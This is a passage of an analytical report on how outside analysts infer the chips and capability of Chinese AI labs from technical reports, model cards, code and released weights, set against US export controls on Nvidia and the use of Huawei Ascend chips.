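# Tracking Chip Use and Capability at Chinese AI Labs from Papers, Code and Released Models

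## What analysts want to know and what Chinese labs publish

Chinese AI developers publish technical reports, software and often the trained models themselves. Researchers, reporters and governments in other countries use this material to work out which computer chips the developers have and how capable their models are. This is open-source intelligence, meaning conclusions drawn from material anyone can lawfully obtain. The chips matter because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

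In November 2026, Will DePue inferred from downloadable model files that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group started out on Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that needs a US licence for export to China (Unemployment Labs, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*). DePue did not claim to know where the chips were, how the companies got access, or whether anyone had violated export controls.

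### Five questions

Gaps like these are normal in this work. An analyst who studies a Chinese lab usually wants to know five things: which chip it used, how many, for which stage of the work, where the chips were and who controlled them, and whether all of this was lawful. People often conflate these questions and draw bad inferences, because answering one does not answer the next.

Analysts can't tell how heavily a company used a chip from the chip's type alone. A company that rents eight Blackwell chips for a week to test its software has used Blackwell, and so has one that trains on three thousand of them for three months.

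Even when analysts have a count of a company's chips, it doesn't show what the chips were used for. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, noted that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for answering users and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Someone who counted all of either company's chips as training chips would badly overestimate how many it had for that purpose. The chips that run a released model may also differ from those that trained it. Chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei demonstrated DeepSeek V4 running on its own Ascend chips from the day of release. The demonstration is good evidence that Ascend chips can run the model, but it provides no evidence about which chips were used to train it.

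Where a chip is and who controls it are also separate questions. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into Malaysia for ByteDance's use. A senior US official said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The same chip could do the same job in both places, but the export rules treat the two places differently. A lab has even less control over the hardware once it puts a model online, since other companies can then run the model on machines the lab has never used. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure now helps Chinese models spread in this way.

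Whether anyone broke the law depends on facts that no model file contains, such as the date of purchase, the seller, where the buyer is headquartered and any licence. Gregory Allen gave the most important example for older models in testimony to the US House science committee. Nvidia could legally sell its H800 chip to China for about a year, until October 2023, and it sold a great many. The closely related H100 was never legal to export there in the period Allen covered. A lab that reports using H800s may therefore have bought them legally, but in Allen's view, one that reports having H100s in its own data centre would be admitting a breach of US law.

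### How a model uses chips

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token from the tokens so far. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

Most large Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights are in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total. According to a deployment guide by the cloud company Hyperstack, each token goes through 16 of 896 experts and uses about 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total. Analysts call the weights each token uses the active parameters, and training compute depends far more on their number than on the total.

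The work on a model comes in three stages:

- Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict tokens across trillions of tokens of text.
- Post-training comes afterwards and shapes behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. It can be far cheaper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) puts the post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 model into its R1 reasoning model at under $300,000.
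- Inference is the running of the finished model for users, and it goes on for as long as the model has any.

The common unit for all three is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. The rule gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training (6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion). A single Nvidia H100 running constantly at its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) would need nearly 220 years to do this. Labs finish in months by using thousands of chips at once.

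Besides speed, a chip's usefulness depends on how much memory it has, how fast it can read that memory, and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes and a Blackwell B200 holds 192, so it takes nine B200s to hold the weights with any memory left for users' conversations. The chips must also read weights from memory repeatedly as the model generates text, so the speed of that transfer (memory bandwidth) is especially important for inference on long texts. When thousands of chips train one model together, they must keep exchanging results, and Blablová and Rahman stress that chips with slow links between them sit idle while they wait for data. A chip can therefore be adequate for inference but poor for a large training run. US regulators have restricted different properties from this list at different times.

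### The chips and their licence status

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, released its first broad rule on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 (date given in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links. It did this with the A800, released in November 2022, and the H800, released in March 2023. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had less computing power. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the German think tank MERICS, reports sales of more than a million H20s in 2024. The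 US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and began granting licences that August in return for 15% of the revenue.

The largest loosening of export controls came on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is below the limit. A B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

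The table is current as of early December 2026. The memory and speed figures come from Blablová and Rahman where they list the chip. For other chips, the speed column notes what sets each one apart.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | US licence status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 or 80 | 312 | Cut off October 2022; under the ceilings for case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
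| H100 | 80 or 96 | 989 | Same as the A100 |
| H800 | – | An H100 with slower links | On sale from March 2023; blocked October 2023; current eligibility doubtful |
| H20 | – | Slowed to fit under the 2023 limits | Licence required since April 2025; licences granted from August 2025; eligibility under the 2026 rule doubtful |
| H200 | – | Under about 1,310, from the TPP ceiling | Presumption of denial until 15 January 2026; case by case since; Nvidia no longer shipping by November 2026 |
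| B200 | 192 | 2,250 | Presumption of denial |
| GB200 | – | Blackwell, like the B200 | Presumption of denial |
| Ascend 910B | 32 (probably too low) | 376 | Chinese chip, no export to license |
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 752 | Chinese chip, no export to license |
| Ascend 950 | – | Successor to the 910 series | Chinese chip, no export to license |

The H800 and H20 are slow enough for the January rule, but the rule covers only chips on sale in the United States and caps shipments to China at half of what American customers have received. A chip that Nvidia made only for China may well not qualify. MERICS describes the 910C as two 910B dies in one package, which would suggest that the 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory.

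A chip with a Chinese label may still have been made or used in violation of US export controls. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that the controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world. They also cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's 910B and shipped them to Huawei shell companies after controls took effect. TSMC says it complied with the rules.

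The US has approved far more H200s for sale to China than are in use. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records, which Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) covered. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, that 879,868 were approved, and that it was unclear how many had arrived. The first H200s reached the mainland only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

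Beijing has held up the rest. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so an American official may count those chips as already in China even though they haven't reached labs on the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. That sum is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or one of the two numbers measures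 something else.

The rules on rented chips have followed a different course. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it also covers exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The guidance did not cover chips that a foreign company owns and a Chinese lab uses over the internet. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule on such remote access, which took effect four days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. By the arithmetic above, that is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s, which is small next to a frontier training run. Data centres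 already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so an analyst who establishes that a Chinese lab rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia in early 2026 would still not know whether anyone had broken the law.

### What the labs publish and who studies it

The published material comes in five main kinds, and they bear on different questions.

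- Technical reports are papers that a lab releases with a model. They describe its design and training, usually with the number of tokens, and sometimes name the chip and the number of chips. DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 H800s for its V3 model.
- Model cards are the short pages that accompany a download. They give the size of the model and how to run it, so any hardware they mention may be the hardware for inference.
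- Code repositories hold software for running or training models. Programmers often write the fastest parts for one particular chip.
- Weights are the trained model itself. MERICS points out that most "open-source" models are really open-weight: the lab shares the weights and keeps the training code and data.
- Live services are the apps and paid connections through which people use a model. Anyone can measure their answers, speed and price.

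Job advertisements are another source of information. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* used those from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba as clues to the skills and hardware the companies needed.

The public record has large gaps. In *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models, reports that model cards, code pages and papers gave no indication of the training chip for more than 40% of the models it examined. MERICS notes that many Chinese companies release slightly older models and keep their most advanced commercial ones closed, so the weights that outsiders can examine may lag behind a company's best models.

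Analysts of Chinese AI labs have different strengths. University groups tend to look at the whole field. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, for example, covers the range of Chinese open-weight developers. Epoch AI keeps databases of models and chips. Think tanks such as MERICS follow industrial policy and supply chains, while SemiAnalysis tests how models run on real hardware. All of them work largely from material that readers can check.

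Reporters and governments can learn things nobody publishes, especially where chips are and how they got there, but outsiders can't check their claims. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had taken apart servers in approved foreign data centres and shipped the Blackwell chips to China for DeepSeek (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Two months later, a US official said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia but declined to tell Reuters how the government knew.

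For most of the time analysts have been watching, the best guess about an undisclosed chip was that it was American. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Even excluding joint projects with American, Australian and British institutions, a clear majority relied on Nvidia. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024. The limited supply of Chinese chips explains much of this. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, compared with roughly a million Nvidia chips that reached China legally.

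That count is now out of date, and because it counts models, it gives a small academic project the same weight as DeepSeek's flagship. More than half of the period it covers also came before the first export controls, when Chinese labs could buy the best Nvidia chips like anyone else. In Hugging Face's audit, Nvidia is still dominant among developers that disclose their training hardware, in both China and the United States, but Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips as well, especially Huawei's Ascend.

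## Reading hardware disclosures in papers and model cards

The most direct evidence about a lab's chips is what the lab has published about them. This is often a single sentence in a report of thirty pages or more, and readers tend to guess at the details it leaves out. Analysts can guard against this by recording the lab's exact words and listing the missing details.

### Recording a disclosure

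The procedure is simple, though tedious:

1. Collect every version of the disclosure: the technical report and its revisions, the model card, the code page, and the company's announcements in English and Chinese. Hugging Face notes that some claims about training on Huawei's chips appear only in Chinese-language announcements.
2. Copy the exact words in the original language, with the date.
3. Note which model the words refer to, the chip, the number of chips and the unit of counting, the length of the run, and the stage of work.
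4. Write "not given" in every remaining gap, and don't fill it from a press report or from what the lab said about another model.

DeepSeek's V3 report names the chip and gives the number of chips and the total chip-hours, which is about as complete as these disclosures get. Four others are less complete, in different ways.

| Model | Chip | Number | Stage | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | H800 | 512 | Reinforcement learning only | Three weeks |
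| Kimi K2 | H800 | Not given | Training | Not given |
| GLM-Image | Ascend | Not given | Training | Not given |
| Xing4.1-Preview | Ascend 910C | 8,192 | Pre-training | Not given |

MiniMax wrote in its 2025 report on M1 that the model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. The figures are consistent with each other, since 512 chips running for 21 days is about 258,000 chip-hours, which puts the rent at $2.07 per chip-hour. But reinforcement learning is a form of post-training, and MiniMax had already pre-trained the underlying model, so the claim that MiniMax "trained M1 on 512 H800s" wrongly applies the number to all of the model's training.

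Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 names the H800 and describes servers with eight chips each, but doesn't give the total number of chips. Moonshot wrote that it could train the model on any multiple of 32 servers, so it must have used at least 256 chips. That is far too few for a model of this size, so the true number is probably much higher. Still, engineering details like this sometimes constrain a number that the lab left out.

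Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, was the only notable lab for which Hugging Face found training documentation that mentions Ascend chips. The documentation is for GLM-Image, an image generator. It doesn't show that Zhipu used Ascend chips to train its language models, which had separate training runs.

### The case of Xing4.1-Preview

In November 2026, the Xingchen AGI Lab at China Telecom, a state-backed carrier, made an unusually detailed hardware disclosure in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models. The largest model it describes in detail has 285 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion, and China Telecom released it as Xing4.1-Preview. The lab says it pre-trained this model on "8,192 Ascend 910C cards". It makes a broader claim about a smaller model with 29 billion weights, which it says it "trained entirely on Ascend NPUs" (an NPU,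 or neural processing unit, is Huawei's term for an AI chip). For the large model, the lab describes the post-training software at length but doesn't name the chips that ran it.

Most of the coverage did not distinguish between pre-training the model on Ascend chips and doing all of its training on them. 云鹏 (2026), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* ("Chinese chips train a Chinese model, for real this time"), followed the report and wrote that the lab did all of the pre-training on Ascend. The technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, 2026), in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开*, wrote that the lab trained the model on those chips from start to finish. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, added that the stack contained no Nvidia hardware. By the formal launch on 4 December, 谭 (2026), in *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*, described the chips, the software framework and the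 whole training process as domestic.

The technical report supports only the narrower claim, that pre-training used Ascend chips, so the right entry is "pre-training; post-training not given". An analyst who worked from the news coverage would record "all stages". That wider claim may well be true, since China Telecom had thousands of Ascend chips available and every reason to use them for post-training too.

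Performance figures need the same care. The report's most striking figure, that a new attention design handles long prompts 4.68 times as fast as an older one, comes from a simulation using Huawei's modelling software. The lab warned that the simulated results may overstate performance in a real deployment. The report also gives a 14.5% gain in training speed, which comes from timing real chips.

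Even the count of 8,192 is ambiguous. The lab called the units "cards", "NPUs" and "accelerators" in different places, while Huawei gave the figure as 8,192 NPUs in an announcement relayed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). A 910C is two dies in one package, with 128 gigabytes of memory in total, and "NPU" could mean either a die or the whole package. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report on training DeepSeek's models on the same chip, lists 64 gigabytes of memory for each "910C NPU" and counts 128 NPUs in eight servers, so it seems to count each die as an NPU. If China Telecom did the same, its 8,192 NPUs would be 4,096 packages, with half the computing power of 8,192 packages.

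One line is enough to prevent this confusion. AMD's MI250 also has two dies. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering report on running a DeepSeek model on that chip, specifies eight dies on four accelerators, "not eight MI250 boards".

### The Hugging Face audit

Reading this closely takes hours per model. To survey the field, Hugging Face automated the search in an audit published on 4 June 2026. Its researchers took roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site in early May and collected each one's model card, along with any linked paper or GitHub code page. A program then searched these documents for words associated with particular chipmakers.

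For Nvidia, the strong signals included "cuda" (Nvidia's system for programming its chips) and "nvidia-smi" (a tool for monitoring them). Chip names such as A100 and H100 counted as medium signals. For Huawei, the strong signals included "ascend", its Chinese name 昇腾, and "mindspore", the training framework that China Telecom used. The program could label a model immediately from a strong signal. If it found only weaker ones, it passed the question to a language model, which had to give a definite answer.

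The program found Nvidia signals for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, and no sign of any training chip for at least 40%. That leaves less than a fifth for all other chipmakers combined, so at least two thirds of the models with any chip signal had one for Nvidia. Closed models are no better documented. The researchers note that Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models.

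Words like "cuda" are weak evidence of training hardware because they often describe how to run a model. Most users have Nvidia chips, so a model card may include instructions for installing CUDA even if the developer never trained on an Nvidia chip. The published keyword tables make this problem worse because they include several tools and chips meant mainly for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, Intel's OpenVINO software and Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips. Two of Baidu's chips are labeled "(inference)" in the tables.

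Xing4.1-Preview came out after the audit, but it is a good test case for the program. Faisal reports that China Telecom offers the weights in several formats, including NVFP4, a compressed format that Nvidia designed for its own chips, and that the full version needs roughly eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A single mention of CUDA in the instructions for running the weights would make the program label the model as an Nvidia one, even though it was pre-trained on Huawei chips. The paper's many mentions of Ascend might add a second label or have no effect, depending on the order in which the program reads the documents.

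The program can also miss Nvidia chips, because its published list omits the H800, H20 and A800, which Nvidia made for China. If a Chinese lab wrote only "we used H800s", the program would find no match on the list, and the label would depend on the language model.

Hugging Face gives no error rate, so it's hard to say which mistake is more common. Checking would take little work, since the code and data are public.

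Someone could draw 100 of the 1,581 Nvidia models at random and read their documents by hand. If 15 of them mentioned CUDA only in instructions for users, the estimated number of Nvidia models would fall to about 1,340, give or take about 100.

Another limitation is that the audit covers popular open models of every size from every country, so its 40% nondisclosure rate is not the rate for leading Chinese labs.

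### Post-training someone else's model

Others can train a lab's model further on hardware that the lab itself never used. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, on Huawei chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that the team included Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research bodies, and that it used "at least 1,000" chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, called the team Huawei-led and gave the number as 1,000 in the headline. The technical report, *SLAI T-Rex*, followed in July, and its title page credits only the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute.

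The report's main result is that Li and colleagues raised V4-Pro's training utilization from 11.67%, with the open-source recipe they started from, to 34.22%, which is 2.93 times as high. Utilization, or MFU, is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. At the peak speed that Blablová and Rahman list for the 910C, the improvement would take each die from about 44 trillion to about 129 trillion useful operations a second.

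Most of the lost time went to moving data between chips, which took up 52% of the time in the team's profile. The slowest calculation was the training step for DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method in which the model uses only selected earlier parts of a long text. This step accounted for 17% of computing time, but the part of the chip that does its arithmetic was busy for less than a tenth of that time. The team divided the work among chips differently, overlapped communication with calculation, and rewrote or merged many of the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. One merged kernel ran almost nine times as fast as the chain of operations it replaced.

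This is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a very large model at reasonable efficiency. The team wrote "up to 34.22%" in their conclusion, so it's safer to treat the figure as the best result than as an average over a long run.

None of it is evidence of how DeepSeek pre-trained V4. Li and colleagues started from the finished weights, which anyone can download, so DeepSeek didn't need to be involved. The report calls one stage "continued pre-training", which here means training the finished model on more text about operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. A search for "DeepSeek-V4", "pre-training" and "Ascend" would find the report and could easily mislead someone who didn't read further.

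The amounts of training also differ greatly. One run on the smaller V4-Flash used 128 NPUs for 800 steps, each with 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens. That is at most 840 million tokens, less than a thousandth of even a one-trillion-token pre-training run.

DeepSeek could have had unpublished software that ran better on Ascend than the public software did, so the low 11.67% baseline doesn't rule out that it pre-trained on Ascend either.

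### Why labs hide or advertise their chips

Labs choose which hardware to disclose, and a Chinese lab that trained on chips it couldn't lawfully obtain has an obvious reason not to name them. The H800, which Nvidia could once sell to China, is much safer to name, which probably helps explain why the best-known disclosures from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all name it. A lab with several kinds of chip can also describe its H800 cluster truthfully without mentioning its other chips.

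If a paper or model card doesn't name the chips used for training, that is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The lab may want to hide its costs from competitors, or may not think the chip worth mentioning. Hugging Face points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which hardware trained which model, even though US export controls don't stop either from buying Nvidia's best chips.

As a rough calculation, suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a lab trained a given model on unlawful chips. Suppose also that labs never disclose their hardware in such cases, and leave it out 40% of the time otherwise, which is about the rate in the audit. A missing disclosure then raises the chance to 38% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4)), which would justify looking further but is far too low to conclude that the lab used unlawful chips.

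By contrast, the incentives mostly favor disclosure when the chips are Chinese. The Shenzhen government said its project would "help enhance the self-reliance of China's AI industry chain", according to Feng. Huawei sells Ascend chips, so each large model trained on them advertises them to customers. 云鹏 presented Xing4.1-Preview as a response to tightening access to foreign computing power. Investors care as well. On 2 December, 第一财经 carried a headline about shares in Ascend's supply chain rising by the daily limit, though it gave no sign that Xing4.1-Preview was the cause.

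Because this publicity is valuable, silence about Chinese chips is somewhat informative. If a leading lab had pre-trained its flagship model entirely on Ascend, it would probably have said so. Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, and the lack of such claims from the labs is a reason to think that few or none had been. But a company with business abroad may prefer not to mention Ascend chips, because US rules treat the use of some of them as a violation anywhere in the world. Hugging Face also notes that news reports widely describe DeepSeek as training on Ascend, although DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports don't disclose it.

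These incentives can create a false trend. If eight of ten models are trained on Nvidia chips and two on Ascend, and every developer names its chip, Ascend's share of disclosures is 20%. If half of the Nvidia users then stop naming their chips, Ascend's share rises to two of six, or 33%, even though nobody has changed hardware. The audit's finding that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips is probably right, because much other evidence supports it, but counts of disclosures alone would exaggerate the speed of the change.

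Disclosures are also likely to make the chips look better than they are, because teams write reports about runs that worked. A lab that spent three months failing to train on Ascend and then went back to Nvidia would have little reason to publish that.

### Checking a boast

China Telecom's announcements have become much easier to check. When it released TeleChat2-115B, it claimed "total self-sufficiency" and tens of thousands of domestic chips but didn't name the supplier, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. That left outsiders almost nothing to test. For the later TeleChat3 series, RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* names the chip, the Ascend 910B, and the MindSpore framework. With Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom added a chip count, step times and detailed measurements of individual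 kernels.

Readers can check some of these details with arithmetic. In its timing tests on 1,024 NPUs, the lab split each layer's calculations 4 ways and each long text 32 ways, and ran 8 such groups in parallel. The product of these numbers is 1,024, which matches the NPU count. Each training step processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens in total, and took 24.5 seconds in the fastest setup. If 8,192 NPUs worked eight times as fast, they would process about 118 billion tokens a day and 10 trillion in 85 days, which is a believable length for a pre-training run. Training on shorter texts would probably be faster.

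Agreement between separate teams is harder to fake. In China Telecom's measurements, a kernel called SparseLightningIndexerGradKLLoss took up a third of the computing time in one layer's forward pass. Li and colleagues found the same kernel among the slowest in their own work on DeepSeek's model. Both teams also found that the 910C is fast at multiplying large matrices but slower at most other operations. China Telecom says it gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones for this reason, which made training about 10% faster. This design suits the chip, and anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that the model uses it.

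This evidence makes it very likely that China Telecom trained large models on Ascend chips, but it is weaker evidence that the lab pre-trained this model only on Ascend. A lab could take the same measurements on 1,024 Ascend chips and do most of the main run on other hardware. It might also design a model for Ascend because it planned to serve users on those chips. There is no public evidence that China Telecom did most of the main run on other hardware, but the engineering numbers don't rule it out.

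Outsiders can check *SLAI T-Rex* more easily than *TeleChat to Xing4*. DeepSeek's weights are public, and the T-Rex team has released configuration files and intends to release its optimized kernels, so another group with enough Ascend chips could try to reproduce the 34.22% figure. Repeating China Telecom's pre-training would require its data and thousands of chips. Outsiders could instead estimate whether 8,192 chips were enough at a plausible utilization, but they would need the total number of tokens and the length of the run, and *TeleChat to Xing4* gives neither.

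## Reading code and software tools for signs of the chip

A lab that doesn't name its chips may still publish software that works well on only one kind, and analysts can find some good clues in that software. But a lab can publish code for a chip it has barely used, and its published code often differs from the code it runs.

### Why code depends on the chip

Most AI code looks the same on every chip. A researcher who writes a new model in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, rarely has to mention the chip at all. The traces are in the lower layers of the software:

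- Communication libraries move data between chips. Nvidia's is called NCCL, AMD's is RCCL and Huawei's is HCCL.
- Each chip multiplies only certain number formats quickly. Nvidia added bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, with Ampere, the generation before Hopper that includes the A100. Hopper added 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and Blackwell added 4-bit ones (FP4).
- Scripts that start a training run contain network settings, such as the number of chips per server and which network cards to use.
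- Programmers write the fastest kernels for one generation of chip, using instructions that other generations lack.

Nvidia gives each chip generation a version number, such as SM90 for Hopper and SM100 for data-centre Blackwell chips. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, a processing block that appears many times on a chip, but the number is not a count of these blocks.

A carefully tuned kernel is much better evidence that somebody cared about a particular chip than a network setting is, because it takes far more work. Anyone can copy a network setting in a second, but a good kernel takes a senior engineer weeks, according to 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, and a chip with bad kernels may reach only 20% of its potential speed.

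### The elimination in *Whack-a-Chip*

In November 2024 Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, tested how far code alone could identify Tencent's chips. Tencent had just released a language model, Hunyuan-Large, along with its weights and training code. They also examined HunyuanDiT, an image generator that Tencent had released in May. They began with a list of Nvidia and AMD chips and eliminated some at each step:

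1. The training scripts for both models use NCCL. The authors write that NCCL doesn't work on AMD chips, so they removed AMD.
2. Both codebases specify bfloat16. Nvidia chips older than Ampere don't support it, so they removed those.
3. The Hunyuan-Large script turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets chips in different servers exchange data without first copying it into the main processor's memory. The authors write that Nvidia limits this feature to data-centre chips, so they removed gaming cards such as the RTX 4090.

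This left a few data-centre chips, including the A100 and the H100. The authors stopped there because they saw no meaningful difference in features between Ampere, Hopper and Ada (a sister generation to Hopper, used mostly for graphics). Blackwell wasn't out yet.

The elimination wasn't needed in this case. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent states in the README file for Hunyuan-Large that it trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China at the time. HunyuanDiT's page names the A100. Both chips are among those left after the elimination, so the method didn't fail, but it was tested on only two cases, and Gupta and colleagues knew the answers in advance. A better test would take twenty repositories whose developers have named their chips, hide the names, and measure how often the elimination keeps the right one.

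### Does each step hold?

NCCL settings in a script don't by themselves show that it ran on Nvidia chips. AMD designed its own library, RCCL, to copy NCCL's interface, including the names of its settings, so that programs written for Nvidia chips need few changes. PyTorch users with AMD chips still select a library called "nccl". A script like Tencent's could therefore run on an AMD cluster, and probably also on accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon, whose software derives from AMD's.

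NCCL is better evidence against Huawei. 雷峰网 notes that Huawei's HCCL has a different interface, so a programmer has to replace the NCCL calls in code written directly for Nvidia chips. Gupta and colleagues considered only Nvidia and AMD, on the grounds that few people used other makers' chips. Leaving out the other makers, including Huawei, was a reasonable shortcut in 2024 but would be a serious omission now. Nvidia was still the right guess for Tencent, mainly because almost every large Chinese model at the time was trained on Nvidia chips.

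The bfloat16 step has a similar problem. Recent AMD and Huawei chips also support the format, so the step is useful only after other evidence points to Nvidia. Even then, it can rule out a chip that was used. HunyuanDiT's page lists V100s as well as A100s, but the step would rule out the V100 because it is older than Ampere, even though Tencent said it used V100s. Tencent may have run them with another format, or used them only to test the finished model. Many codebases let the user choose the format, so a mention of bfloat16 doesn't mean that every chip in the project used it.

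GPUDirect RDMA is harder to judge. Two of the settings that Gupta and colleagues quote, NCCL_P2P_DISABLE=0 and NCCL_IB_DISABLE=0, only leave a feature on, which is already the library's default. If the hardware can't transfer data directly, NCCL copies it through the main processor's memory instead, and training continues more slowly. The script would therefore also run on chips without GPUDirect RDMA.

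Another setting in the script, NCCL_IB_CUDA_SUPPORT, had no effect by 2024 because Nvidia had dropped it from NCCL years earlier. Somebody probably copied the whole block from an older script. If so, the block partly reflects the cluster the older script was written for.

Nvidia also enforces some of these limits in its driver software rather than in the chip. Gupta and colleagues describe how Tiny Corp, a startup, released modified drivers in 2024 that let RTX 4090 gaming cards exchange data directly. Those drivers apply to cards in the same machine, while the Tencent script is for servers that each have eight chips and several network cards working together. Few people would build such a system around gaming cards, so Gupta and colleagues are very likely right to conclude that Tencent used data-centre chips.

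The authors are less convincing about who owned the servers. The script adjusts network timeouts and traffic classes, which cloud customers can rarely do, and they take this as a clue that Tencent used its own machines. But Tencent runs a large cloud business, so its engineers could presumably adjust those settings there too.

### Telling apart chips that are closely related

Checking number formats can take the elimination one step further than Gupta and colleagues did. Hopper and Ada chips can multiply FP8 numbers directly but an A100 cannot, so a training script that turns on FP8 multiplication rules out the A100. A mention of "8-bit" alone does not, because the A100 is fast at 8-bit integers.

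DeepSeek's matrix library, *DeepGEMM*, provides a stronger signal. An early version requires a Hopper chip that supports "sm_90a", where the "a" marks instructions specific to Hopper. Code compiled this way doesn't run on an A100 or Blackwell. The benchmark table includes a speed of 1,233 TFLOP/s, which is above the H100's 16-bit peak of 989, so the arithmetic must have used a format smaller than 16 bits.

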